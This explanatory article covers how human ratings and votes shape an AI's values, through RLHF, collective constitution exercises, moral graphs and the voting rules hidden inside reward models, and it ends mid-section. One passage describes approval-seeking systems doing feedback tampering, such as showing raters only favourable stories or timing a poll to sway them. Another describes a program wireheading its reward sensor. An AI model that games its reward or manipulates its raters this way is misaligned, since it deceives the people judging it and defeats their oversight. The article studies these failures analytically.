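# Choosing an AI's values by human approval or by vote, and how such systems can come to pursue the approval itself

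## How ratings and votes can set an AI's values

An artificial intelligence (AI) system whose choices affect people needs a way to tell better actions from worse ones. Its moral theory, in the sense used here, is whatever it uses to do this, such as a list of written principles, a set of weights on rival ethical views, or a scoring function learned from examples. Developers can write the moral theory in advance, but some researchers and companies prefer to start with a rough version, have people rate or vote on the system's conduct, and revise the theory to fit the result. In this cycle, the approval loop, the revised system acts, people judge it again, and the theory changes again.

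Using ratings or votes to set an AI's values is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) separates the technical question of how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them from the normative question of which values to encode. Human ratings can help answer either question, since a company may use them to teach a model values it has already chosen or to let the raters choose the values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, complain that writers on alignment often fail to distinguish these two uses. Using human ratings does not by itself make a training method democratic, because the ratings could come from a panel of ethicists instead of the public.

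### Why designers ask other people

The case for putting an AI's values to a vote usually starts from disagreement about ethics. Reasonable people differ over which considerations matter in a decision and how much weight each should get. Steingrüber and Baum think this should leave designers unsure what the right answer is, and even whether there is a single one. A designer who could prove a moral theory correct could cite the proof to anyone who objected to living under it. Without a proof, designers need another justification, and a vote is supposed to provide one because the people affected had a say. Gabriel thinks even great confidence in one theory would not be enough, because other people would still reject it. He argues that designers should look for principles that people with many different outlooks can accept.

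Another motive for using ratings or votes is a reluctance to impose one's own views. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) traces this reluctance to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who held in 2004 that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al. 2024), a project that involved staff of the AI developer Anthropic, reported a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how language models behave.

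Another, more practical reason is that people can often recognise good conduct that they could not define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. To specify the task in advance, an engineer would have to write a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a high score when the egg is properly scrambled and a low score otherwise. If the formula is only roughly right, the robot may satisfy it and still ruin the egg. A person watching the robot can easily tell whether the egg is properly scrambled. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the same case for language models, where a good answer depends on tacit knowledge and on small trade-offs that nobody has managed to write down.

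Values also change. Rachel Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI had succeeded, and that people had used the resulting system, with its 1950s values, as widely as they use language models today. The system would have held later generations to a moral consensus they no longer shared, which is known as value lock-in. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) therefore suggests consulting the affected population periodically, by vote or some other means, and updating the model's behaviour to match.

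Designers who use ratings or votes still have to make ethical choices. Seth Baum points out that before any vote, someone has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A vote cannot settle these questions, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in it. Baum also finds that two popular arguments for asking the public conflict with each other. One appeals to fairness and the other to the wisdom of crowds. The second argument needs a standard by which the crowd's answers are better. If that standard comes from the crowd, the argument is circular, and if it comes from the designer, the outcome still depends on the designer's ethics.

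Condorcet's jury theorem is a mathematical version of the wisdom of crowds. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet those conditions. Weaker conditions can be enough, but someone has to show that they hold, and a large enough panel of experts might meet them too. The argument from recognising good conduct is more secure than the arguments from fairness and from crowds, because it needs neither of their premises. However, it only gives a reason for somebody to judge examples, and doesn't settle who that should be.

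### A scarce medicine

Suppose a city has too little of a medicine, and an AI system decides which patients receive it. Rule A gives a dose to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it, rule B considers both years gained and severity of illness, and rule C gives it to the sickest patient. A moderately ill patient would gain twenty years, a severely ill one twelve, and a dying one a single year. Rule A favours the moderately ill patient, rule C favours the dying one, and rule B favours the severely ill one if it gives years gained and severity roughly equal weight.

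Of 100 residents, 51 rank A over B over C, and the other 49 rank B over C over A.

Real populations divide over the same principles. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey in Jordan, 48.5% of 754 participants facing one scenario chose "sickest first" as the main principle, and a combination of principles came second. The physicians among them split evenly between the two. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, a review of research on public attitudes, found a body of evidence that people will give up some total health gain to favour the severely ill, but the size of this preference depends heavily on how researchers set up the question.

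### One turn of the loop

The loop starts with a moral theory already in place. Say the city's system begins with rule A. It allocates a month's doses or, more cautiously, publishes the allocation it would make and waits. Residents look at the cases and might give a score out of ten, choose between two allocations, or rank the three rules. Each resident's judgment is an approval rating. The system receives only the record of that rating, the approval signal. Both can differ from what the resident would endorse if she fully understood the case. A resident who read a wrong survival figure, for example, may approve of an allocation she would otherwise have condemned.

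Next, the system or its operators combine the hundred responses into one result, by averaging them or by a voting rule, and use it to revise the theory. The revision might be modest, such as putting a little weight on severity, or drastic, such as replacing rule A with rule B. The system allocates the following month's doses under the revised theory, and the residents judge the new allocation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of the loop already in wide use. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant method of fitting language models to human preferences. People compare a model's answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is e^r₁ /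 (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of 0.85 for answer 1 means about 70%. Developers then train the first model to give answers that score higher.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human choices to train software agents on video games and simulated robot tasks. As an agent practised, contractors watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The program repeatedly refitted its reward function to their choices while the agent trained on the latest version. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which the researchers had no obvious formula. Collecting new comparisons throughout training also kept the agent from exploiting weak spots in the learned function.

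People's judgments can also change an AI's written principles, through a much slower feedback loop. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank four possible answers to each of a set of contentious prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers, and in one version of the process a reasoning model, turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI kept control of the revision and did not go back to the participants to ask whether the final wording was what they had meant.

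Other designs use models of the voters. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, fitted a model of people's preferences to data from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that posed dilemmas about self-driving cars, and combined the modelled preferences whenever a new dilemma came up. Freedman's pipeline represents each person as a short list of weights on a shared set of scoring functions. A "jury" of these modelled people votes on the AI's candidate answers. When values shift, the developers collect a few new comparisons and fit weights for new jurors, without repeating the resource-intensive work of building the scoring functions. So far she has tried it only on simulated raters, whose values she set to resemble those of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

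### Command, evidence or quantity

Now suppose the city's system proposes rule B, and 70 of the hundred residents approve. They are the 49 who like B best and 21 of the 51 who prefer A. How the system uses that 70% approval depends on its design.

The system can treat the vote as a command, which is literal vote-following. A majority voted to adopt rule B, so the system allocates by rule B as worded. It would do the same if only 51% had approved, and the 30 objectors have no influence on what happens next. The vote also applies only to what its wording covers, so if the hospital later runs short of ventilators, the system has no instruction about them and must wait for another ballot.

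The residents' answers can instead be evidence, and Coyne distinguishes two things they may be evidence of. If they are evidence of what the community wants, the 70% is itself the finding. It is accurate to within about nine percentage points if the hundred are a random sample of the city, and the system should keep the percentage rather than treat it as a simple yes. If the answers are evidence of what is right, whatever the community wants, a 70% majority of well-informed and independent judges could justify far more than 70% confidence in rule B. The same majority would justify very little confidence if everyone had relied on one misleading news report.

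Either way, the system can learn things that were not on the ballot. For example, the objectors might mind only that rule B sometimes gives a dose to a patient who will gain a few weeks. A system that treats approval as evidence might then add a minimum benefit to the rule and apply what it learned to the ventilators. It might also reject rule B if it discovered that the residents had voted on wrong survival figures.

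In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) mathematically compared a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. They proved that an ideal robot of the second kind does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and does better whenever the person sometimes gives mistaken orders. They have in mind cases like a self-driving car ignoring a child who has switched on manual control by accident. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the obedient robot can do better.

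Finally, a system can treat the 70% as a quantity to maximise. An approval-seeking system is one whose training or design aims at the highest possible approval signal. It might add the minimum benefit, as before. It might also leave rule B alone and show residents only stories of severely ill patients who recovered, or ask the question in the week after a popular local figure fell gravely ill. Those last two moves are feedback tampering, because they raise the signal by influencing the raters and what they know, without improving the allocation. If each of these moves brings approval to 80%, the score gives the system no reason to prefer the honest one. Not every design based on ratings works on the recorded score in this way. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes Paul Christiano's idea of an approval-directed agent, which chooses each action by the rating it expects its overseer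 would give.

It is harder in practice than in theory to have a system treat reward as evidence of what is valuable rather than as the quantity to maximise. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the program's goal is to maximise this reward, a clever enough program will tamper with its own sensor so that it always reads 1. The natural remedy is to have the program treat the reward as evidence about which positions are worth reaching. Everitt and Hutter proved that this change alone achieves nothing. In their model, the program's best estimate of a position's worth, after it sees the reward, equals the reward. It therefore counts a sensor stuck at 1 as proof of success and chooses exactly as the reward-maximiser would. They had to restrict which actions the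 program may take before its choices differed from the reward-maximiser's.

RLHF uses human judgments in both ways, first as evidence and then as a score to raise. While developers fit the reward model, each comparison is evidence about what people prefer. Coyne would add that it matters whose preferences the developers are trying to learn. OpenAI's researchers, for example, said openly that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, to their own preferences. Once the reward model is finished, training changes the answers in whatever way raises its score.

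## Who is asked, and what they are asked to judge

In the medicine example, the city polled a hundred residents, but someone had to choose them and write the question. Baum identifies three choices behind any such vote: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). He finds that writers on AI ethics have focused on measurement and social choice theorists on aggregation, so standing has received the least attention.

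### Who counts

Designers who never consider whose values should count still give some people standing. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from the people inside it. Driving faster saves them time but uses more energy and exposes everyone else to more pollution. According to one study he cites, the car's energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13% depending on how its makers program it. If the car learns only from its occupants, people outside who breathe its fumes have no influence on how fast it drives.

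The obvious remedy is to ask everyone the system affects. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose that a system powerful enough to affect all of humanity should be guided by the considered preferences of every human being, and that a local system should be guided by those of the people it affects. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, also count everyone affected as a stakeholder, but accept that regulators or advocacy groups may have to speak for people without technical knowledge. In the medicine example, asking everyone affected would include patients from outlying villages who depend on the city's hospital.

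Many of the people whose values might count are hard to poll. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Baum thinks leaving children out may do little harm as long as their parents take part, although young people differ from their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. Future generations don't have parents taking part on their behalf. People tend to value later events less than present ones, and those not yet born could vastly outnumber everyone now alive. An AI guided only by the views of living people might let them use up resources that their descendants will need.

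Animals could also be given standing. Robots already manage livestock on some farms, and Baum worries that a robot that learned its values only from people would continue the cruelties of factory farming, or make them worse if it replaced a sympathetic farmhand and adopted a manager's indifference. A robot that also took account of the animals might treat them better even if that reduced the food supply, and in the extreme case might set them free. Baum also considers standing for AI systems, but copies of a single program could then outvote the whole human population.

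Deciding whom to exclude is also hard. Few people would want a serial killer to help train a self-driving car, but the designer would need a test for who is unfit, and ideas of madness and deviance have changed a great deal over time.

Who should be asked depends partly on why the designer is asking. Fairness gives everyone affected a claim to take part, however little they know, but if the designer is relying on crowds to judge well, only people whose judgments improve the result need to be included. In his talk *Rational group decision-making* (2019), the political scientist Mahendra Prasad gives the example of a class of three-year-olds who have to decide when to cross a road and who all adopt the opinion of a four-year-old bully. A majority vote would be dangerous because the children know little about traffic and their votes amount to a single opinion. The teacher should decide for now,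 while Prasad would teach the children about roads and weaken the bully's influence until they could judge for themselves. He also points out that Condorcet, the author of the jury theorem, wanted everyone to vote regardless of race or sex, because more voters make the majority more reliable when the theorem's conditions hold.

### Finding out what they think

Designers can learn people's values by holding a vote, running a survey, watching what people do or buy, or scanning their brains. Different methods give very different answers, so the choice matters more than it would if each person had one consistent set of values. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value a gain because it comes later. The yearly discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit due in a year is worth about 6% more than the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it is worth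 nothing. Some of the spread arose because the studies covered different things, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to their methods. An AI that learned from people could therefore give the future a great deal of weight or none, depending on the method its designer picked.

A single person can be inconsistent too. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving would suggest to a car's designer that she wants speed, while her answers to a questionnaire would suggest that she wants to save energy. Either could be her real view. Consulting her was supposed to spare the designer from making value judgments, but choosing between the two measures means deciding whether her time matters more than cleaner air for other people.

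Some proposals try to avoid the inconsistency by working out what people would want after more thought. The best known is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Baum doubts that more thought always improves a person's ethics. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. One philosopher is weak evidence about reflection in general, and Baum leaves open whether such cases are typical. A designer who relies on these imagined views also has to decide how long the reflection lasts and whether people do it alone or in groups.

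None of these methods works directly for animals or for people who do not exist yet, so a proxy has to answer for them. The designer has to choose that proxy, and if each future person counts as much as a living one, the proxy for future people could outweigh everybody else.

### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Baum argues that a process can reconsider its own rules only by using the rules it already has. If the public were asked to decide who should be asked and what they should judge, the existing rules would still determine who took part in that decision. In the United States, for example, women got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

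In the medicine example, the hundred residents prefer rule A (most years gained) to rule B (years gained and severity) by 51 to 49. If 20 villagers who use the same hospital also voted, and all of them preferred rule B, it would win by 69 to 51. The city could hold a ballot on whether to admit the villagers. If everyone understands that admitting them would change which rule wins, the villagers lose by 51 to 49 when only residents vote, but win by 69 to 51 when they vote too. Each electorate votes to keep itself as it is, and a further ballot on who should vote would raise the same question.

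*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes the problem of keeping a procedure legitimate when its designers have to impose some values to set it up, which Prasad calls the democratic imposition problem. Gabriel agrees that social choice seems unable to settle these deeper questions. Bachmann and colleagues still want the public to decide how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice, so that developers cannot override people on technical grounds. A council might well be more trustworthy than a company, but somebody would still have to appoint it, and would impose some values in doing so.

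Baum concludes that asking people can reduce how far designers impose their own views but cannot eliminate it, and he thinks this strengthens the case for choosing an AI's values in advance. It does so only by removing an apparent advantage of voting. Baum says that a designer who writes a moral theory by hand also has to decide whether future people and animals count. That designer makes the decision without consulting anyone.

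### Judging single answers

Once designers know whom to ask, they have to decide what to ask them to judge. Bachmann and colleagues list decisions at every stage of development that people could have a say in, starting with whether to build the system at all. In the exercises described below, participants judged only how a system should behave.

The most common question, and the one used in RLHF, is which of several answers or actions is better. Raters can reply without an ethical theory. The system receives a choice or a ranking for one request, but not the reason for it. A resident who approves of this month's allocation may like the rule behind it, or may just be glad that her neighbour got a dose. The system also learns nothing about answers she wasn't shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in representative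 samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers language models typically give. If all the candidate answers are similar, raters who want something different cannot show it. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied answers and released 233,319 comparisons between them for other developers to train on.

OpenAI asked people to judge single answers in its 2025 collective alignment exercise. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 invented prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI had chosen the prompts, and a model had written three of the four answers to represent different opinions. The 80% agreement between the participants and OpenAI's Model Spec was measured against a language model's reading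 of the Spec. Developers had trained that model on human preference data, which may have pulled its reading towards what people tend to like.

Participants also saw each answer in isolation. Someone might rank a sexually explicit answer highly without thinking about children who use the same chatbot. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposed changes, they considered risks that the rankings could not reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. These were real gaps in what participants had judged, but they also allowed the company to set aside a public preference for reasons the public never had a chance to answer.

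The exercise changed the wording of the Model Spec but did not itself train a model. OpenAI kept the final say and said it was less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of several ways the company learns what to revise.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, which contains more of the data provided by the same participants and recovers some of the missing reasons. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives, in rural Senegal. The positively rated criteria included both leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for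 it and including the Islamic context of the practice. The rankings alone would not have shown this conflict. The researchers released about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. The short version omits both of the conflicting criteria for the polygyny prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

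They then tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 raters, including 297 who had not taken part before. Individual raters preferred the answer that better met the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The criteria matched the raters' average ranking for about three in four pairs of answers. They therefore predict the group's preferences fairly well but any one person's only weakly. The exercise produced a scoring tool and did not change any model. OpenAI states that the criteria are the participants' views, not its own.

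A still newer approach, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), turns responses to the Integrated Values Survey into synthetic comparisons between chatbot answers, without showing anyone the answers. The survey has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, so this approach includes people from far more countries than the other exercises did. The drawback is that a computer program has to predict which chatbot answer a person would prefer from what she said about her values in the survey.

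### Judging dilemmas

A dilemma makes people trade one consideration against another. In the medicine example, people might have to choose which of two patients, who differ only in age, gets a single dose. Researchers can vary one feature at a time to estimate how much weight people give it, which they could hardly do from approval of a whole month's allocation.

The largest exercise of this kind is the Moral Machine website, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The possible victims varied in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally, and some were pets. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.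 The strongest preferences were to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for sparing the young was weaker in the cluster that included many Asian countries.

Anyone could take part, so the sample was not representative despite its huge size. Visitors who gave their details were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. The format also gave visitors who thought a car should ignore age no way to say so. They could only choose between the child and the pensioner on some other ground. Real drivers seldom have exactly two options or know for certain who will die. Conitzer (2023), a computer scientist who works on moral decisions by AI, notes that others have also objected that a system that learns from people's moral choices will at best decide as well as people do now.

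Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting model from these answers as a research prototype, and it never controlled a real car. Governments and manufacturers still made the final decisions. In 2017, a German ethics commission had already advised against distinguishing between victims by age, whatever the public might prefer.

### Judging general principles

People can also vote on the rules themselves. The system then gets a written principle that covers many cases and that anyone can read. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as an advantage over RLHF, because the public can debate a written principle much more easily than thousands of choices by paid raters. But the system gets no guidance on how to apply the principle, or on what to do when two principles conflict. Residents may agree almost unanimously that the hospital should treat patients fairly and still disagree about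 who should get the last dose.

Collective Constitutional AI put such principles to a vote and then trained a model on the winners. Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

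The researchers made many decisions that shaped the finished principles. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. One statement they removed said that the AI should report illegal activity; they reasoned that the model had no way to do so. They then kept the statements with the most support across two clusters of opinion, stopping at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

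About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and it described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour. A small group of developers at Anthropic had chosen the principles in the company's own constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

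Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the written principles that a language model uses to compare answers during training. The language model's choices replace some of the human ratings. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers on political questions were two to three percentage points less representative of American opinion across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

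Since everything else in the training was the same, the vote plausibly changed how the model behaved. It is less clear whether the model followed what people had voted for, because the researchers had no direct measure of that and left the model to settle conflicts between principles. The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic kept control of the principles for its products. According to Claude 3's documentation, Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on being accessible to people with disabilities, to that model's constitution.

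### Judging which of two values is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, think exercises like this one on Polis collect the wrong material. The statements people had approved included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Nearly everyone can agree with the second because it doesn't say what the right thing is. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted something specific enough to guide an answer, and wanted people to judge how values relate to one another.

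The study's participants were 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked the participant what a good reply should pay attention to. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked for the reason behind it, or about a time when they had lived by that value. It then wrote a values card, a short list of what someone with that value pays attention to. A card about honesty, for example, might list precise wording and chances for the other person to reply. About 97% of participants arrived at a card.

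Next, each participant read three short stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one card's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers defined a wiser value as one that clarified what had mattered in the old value or balanced it against other concerns. When most people who judged a move agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second and labelled it with a context, such as advising someone in distress. The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. If some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge C wiser than A, a system using the graph has some reason to prefer C to B even if nobody compared them.

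About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own card had ended up in a fair place, including people whose card had lost to another. They also rated the process as more legitimate than two groups of 300 people rated similar exercises on Polis. Some of that satisfaction may have come from spending 15 minutes putting their views into words with an interviewer's help.

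The researchers also hoped that the graph would bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. They found 60 interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those interviews, "Informed Autonomy", climbed towards the top of the graph as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The result is encouraging, but it is based on only one value, which appeared in about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%).

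In another test, participants were about as likely to endorse a card from a different question (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but the figures would be the same if people approved of agreeable-sounding cards without paying much attention to the question.

This time, the participant's verdict gets lost. One participant wrote that the girl would be committing murder by having an abortion. The interview turned this into a card about faith, and a related card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", then ranked above it in the graph. That card would have the chatbot consider her own relationship with her religion and her conscience. Most participants whose card lost endorsed the winner, but the system would not receive the claim that abortion is murder. Where two groups want incompatible things and no balancing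 value exists, Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their method cannot resolve the conflict, and suggest a vote or separate models for different people. They also leave open how far a persuasive story can sway people's judgment of what is wiser. This matters a great deal because GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom.

OpenAI supported the work through a grant programme for public input on AI. The paper presents the finished graph but does not train a model on it, so the participants' judgments did not change any system's behaviour. A developer who used the graph would still have to decide how to train a model on it.

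## Combining conflicting judgments into one standard

However designers collect people's judgments, some will conflict, but a system with one moral theory needs a single standard. RLHF makes the conflict easy to overlook because developers usually pool all the raters' comparisons without regard to who made them, then fit one reward model, as though everyone were measuring the same quantity with some error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a model this way amounts to combining the raters' preferences by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

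### The voting rule inside a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual formula for predicting a preference from two reward scores, e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Developers fit it by finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The theorem covers an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward function that can give each answer any score. In that case, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is how often a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. On a ballot with three options, the same rule gives two points to each voter's first choice, one to her second and none to her last.

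A fitted Bradley-Terry model's rewards rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Suppose the current rewards predict that an answer will win 60% of its comparisons, averaged over its rivals, and it really wins 70%. Raising its reward makes the data more probable. If it wins less often than predicted, lowering its reward does the same. At the best fit neither change helps, so each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one, which is its Borda score. An answer with a higher reward also has a higher predicted average win rate, because the model predicts that it does better against every rival, so the two orders match. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

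In the medicine example, 51 residents rank rule A (most years gained) over B (years and severity) over C (sickest first), and 49 rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so A wins a majority vote. The Borda points are 102 for A, 149 for B and 49 for C, so a reward model scores B highest. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the residents' choices gives B a reward of about 0.71, A a reward of 0 and C a reward of −0.80.

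| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first rule | Fitted model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about every pair and picks the wrong winner between A and B. Its averages are right, though. Rule A wins 51% of its comparisons in the data, and the model's predictions for A, 33% and 69%, also average 51%.

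Further training can turn B's lead into near certainty. In an idealised formula from Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(kr), where *k* is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a system starts out equally likely to propose A or B, it becomes twice as likely to propose B as A with *k* = 1, and about 1,200 times as likely with *k* = 10, even though most residents prefer A.

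Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small simulation. The simulated people agreed about the value of most options, but half of them valued the remaining fifth highly and the other half thought those options worthless. These divisive options had the highest average value, but the fitted model, which closely followed the Borda count, ranked them below many options that everyone thought fairly good.

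### The case for A and the case for B

Rule A beats each rival head to head, and 51 people put it first. If the city adopted B, most residents would vote to switch to A. The argument for B is that nobody puts it last, while 49 residents put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring widely acceptable answers, so it tends to choose compromises over polarising answers. Critics object that it rewards blandness, because an answer that some people love and others hate can lose to one that nobody minds.

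B's lead also depends on C being on the list. B gets 51 of its points from A's supporters, all because they rank it above C. If the city had never proposed C, the same residents would have put A ahead of B by 51 to 49, and so would the reward model. A defender of B could argue that the comparison with C is useful because it shows that A's supporters like C even less than B, but a ranking doesn't show whether that difference is trivial or huge.

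Developers can end up choosing between rules A and B for the city's medicine without noticing, because the choice can depend on a step that looks like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects record only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the size of the majority as noise. A model fitted to those labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the model would now rank A first.

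### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no voting rule has every property one might want. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If everyone ranks X above Y, the group should too, and the group's order of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two. He showed that only a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's ranking always becomes the group's, meets both conditions.

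The Borda rule breaks the condition about third options, since dropping C reverses the order of A and B. Noothigattu and colleagues give another case, with five options, in which removing two losers changes the winner. This worries them because a self-driving car would face a different set of options in every emergency, so its choices might be glaringly inconsistent.

Majority voting on each pair respects that condition but may fail to produce a ranking. If 34 people rank A over B over C, 33 rank B over C over A, and 33 rank C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent. A reward model can't represent such a cycle because it gives each option a single numerical score.

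Arrow's theorem shows only that a rule must fail for some sets of rankings, and many real disagreements may not be among them. It therefore doesn't show that group decisions are arbitrary or that all voting rules are equally bad. If people's views lie along one scale, and each person prefers options nearer her own position, majority preferences don't form a cycle. The medicine example is like this, with years gained at one end and severity at the other, and the majority ranking is A, B, C. The theorem also covers only rules that work from rankings. It doesn't apply to a rule that adds up how strongly people feel, but then someone has to decide whether one resident's eight out of ten means the same as another's. The theorem also doesn't rule out choosing by lot or building different models for different people.

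### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose someone adds a fourth option to the city's list, a copy of rule A with a longer application form, and everyone ranks it just below A. The residents still rank A, B and C as they did before. With four options, a first place is worth three points, and the totals are now 202 for A, 198 for B, 102 for the copy and 98 for C. Adding the copy gave A 100 extra points and B only 49, so A now wins.

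Reward models share this weakness. Developers usually sample the answers they show to raters from a language model, which tends to give the same few answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer depends on the sampling, but that number can change the rewards of all the other answers. Developers can easily merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases lie close together, so they split the weight of one region. If people's preferences are similar for similar answers, adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards. The designer still has to choose how to measure similarity, and some measures place two answers close together when they differ only by the word "not" and have opposite meanings.

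### Overruling a unanimous preference

A real reward model cannot give each answer a separate score. It has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it computes the score from an answer's features, and a change to the weight of one feature moves the scores of many answers at once. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They tested it against two axioms, or minimum standards, from social choice theory:

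- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it must get the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices on all the pairs form one ranking, and the model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so.

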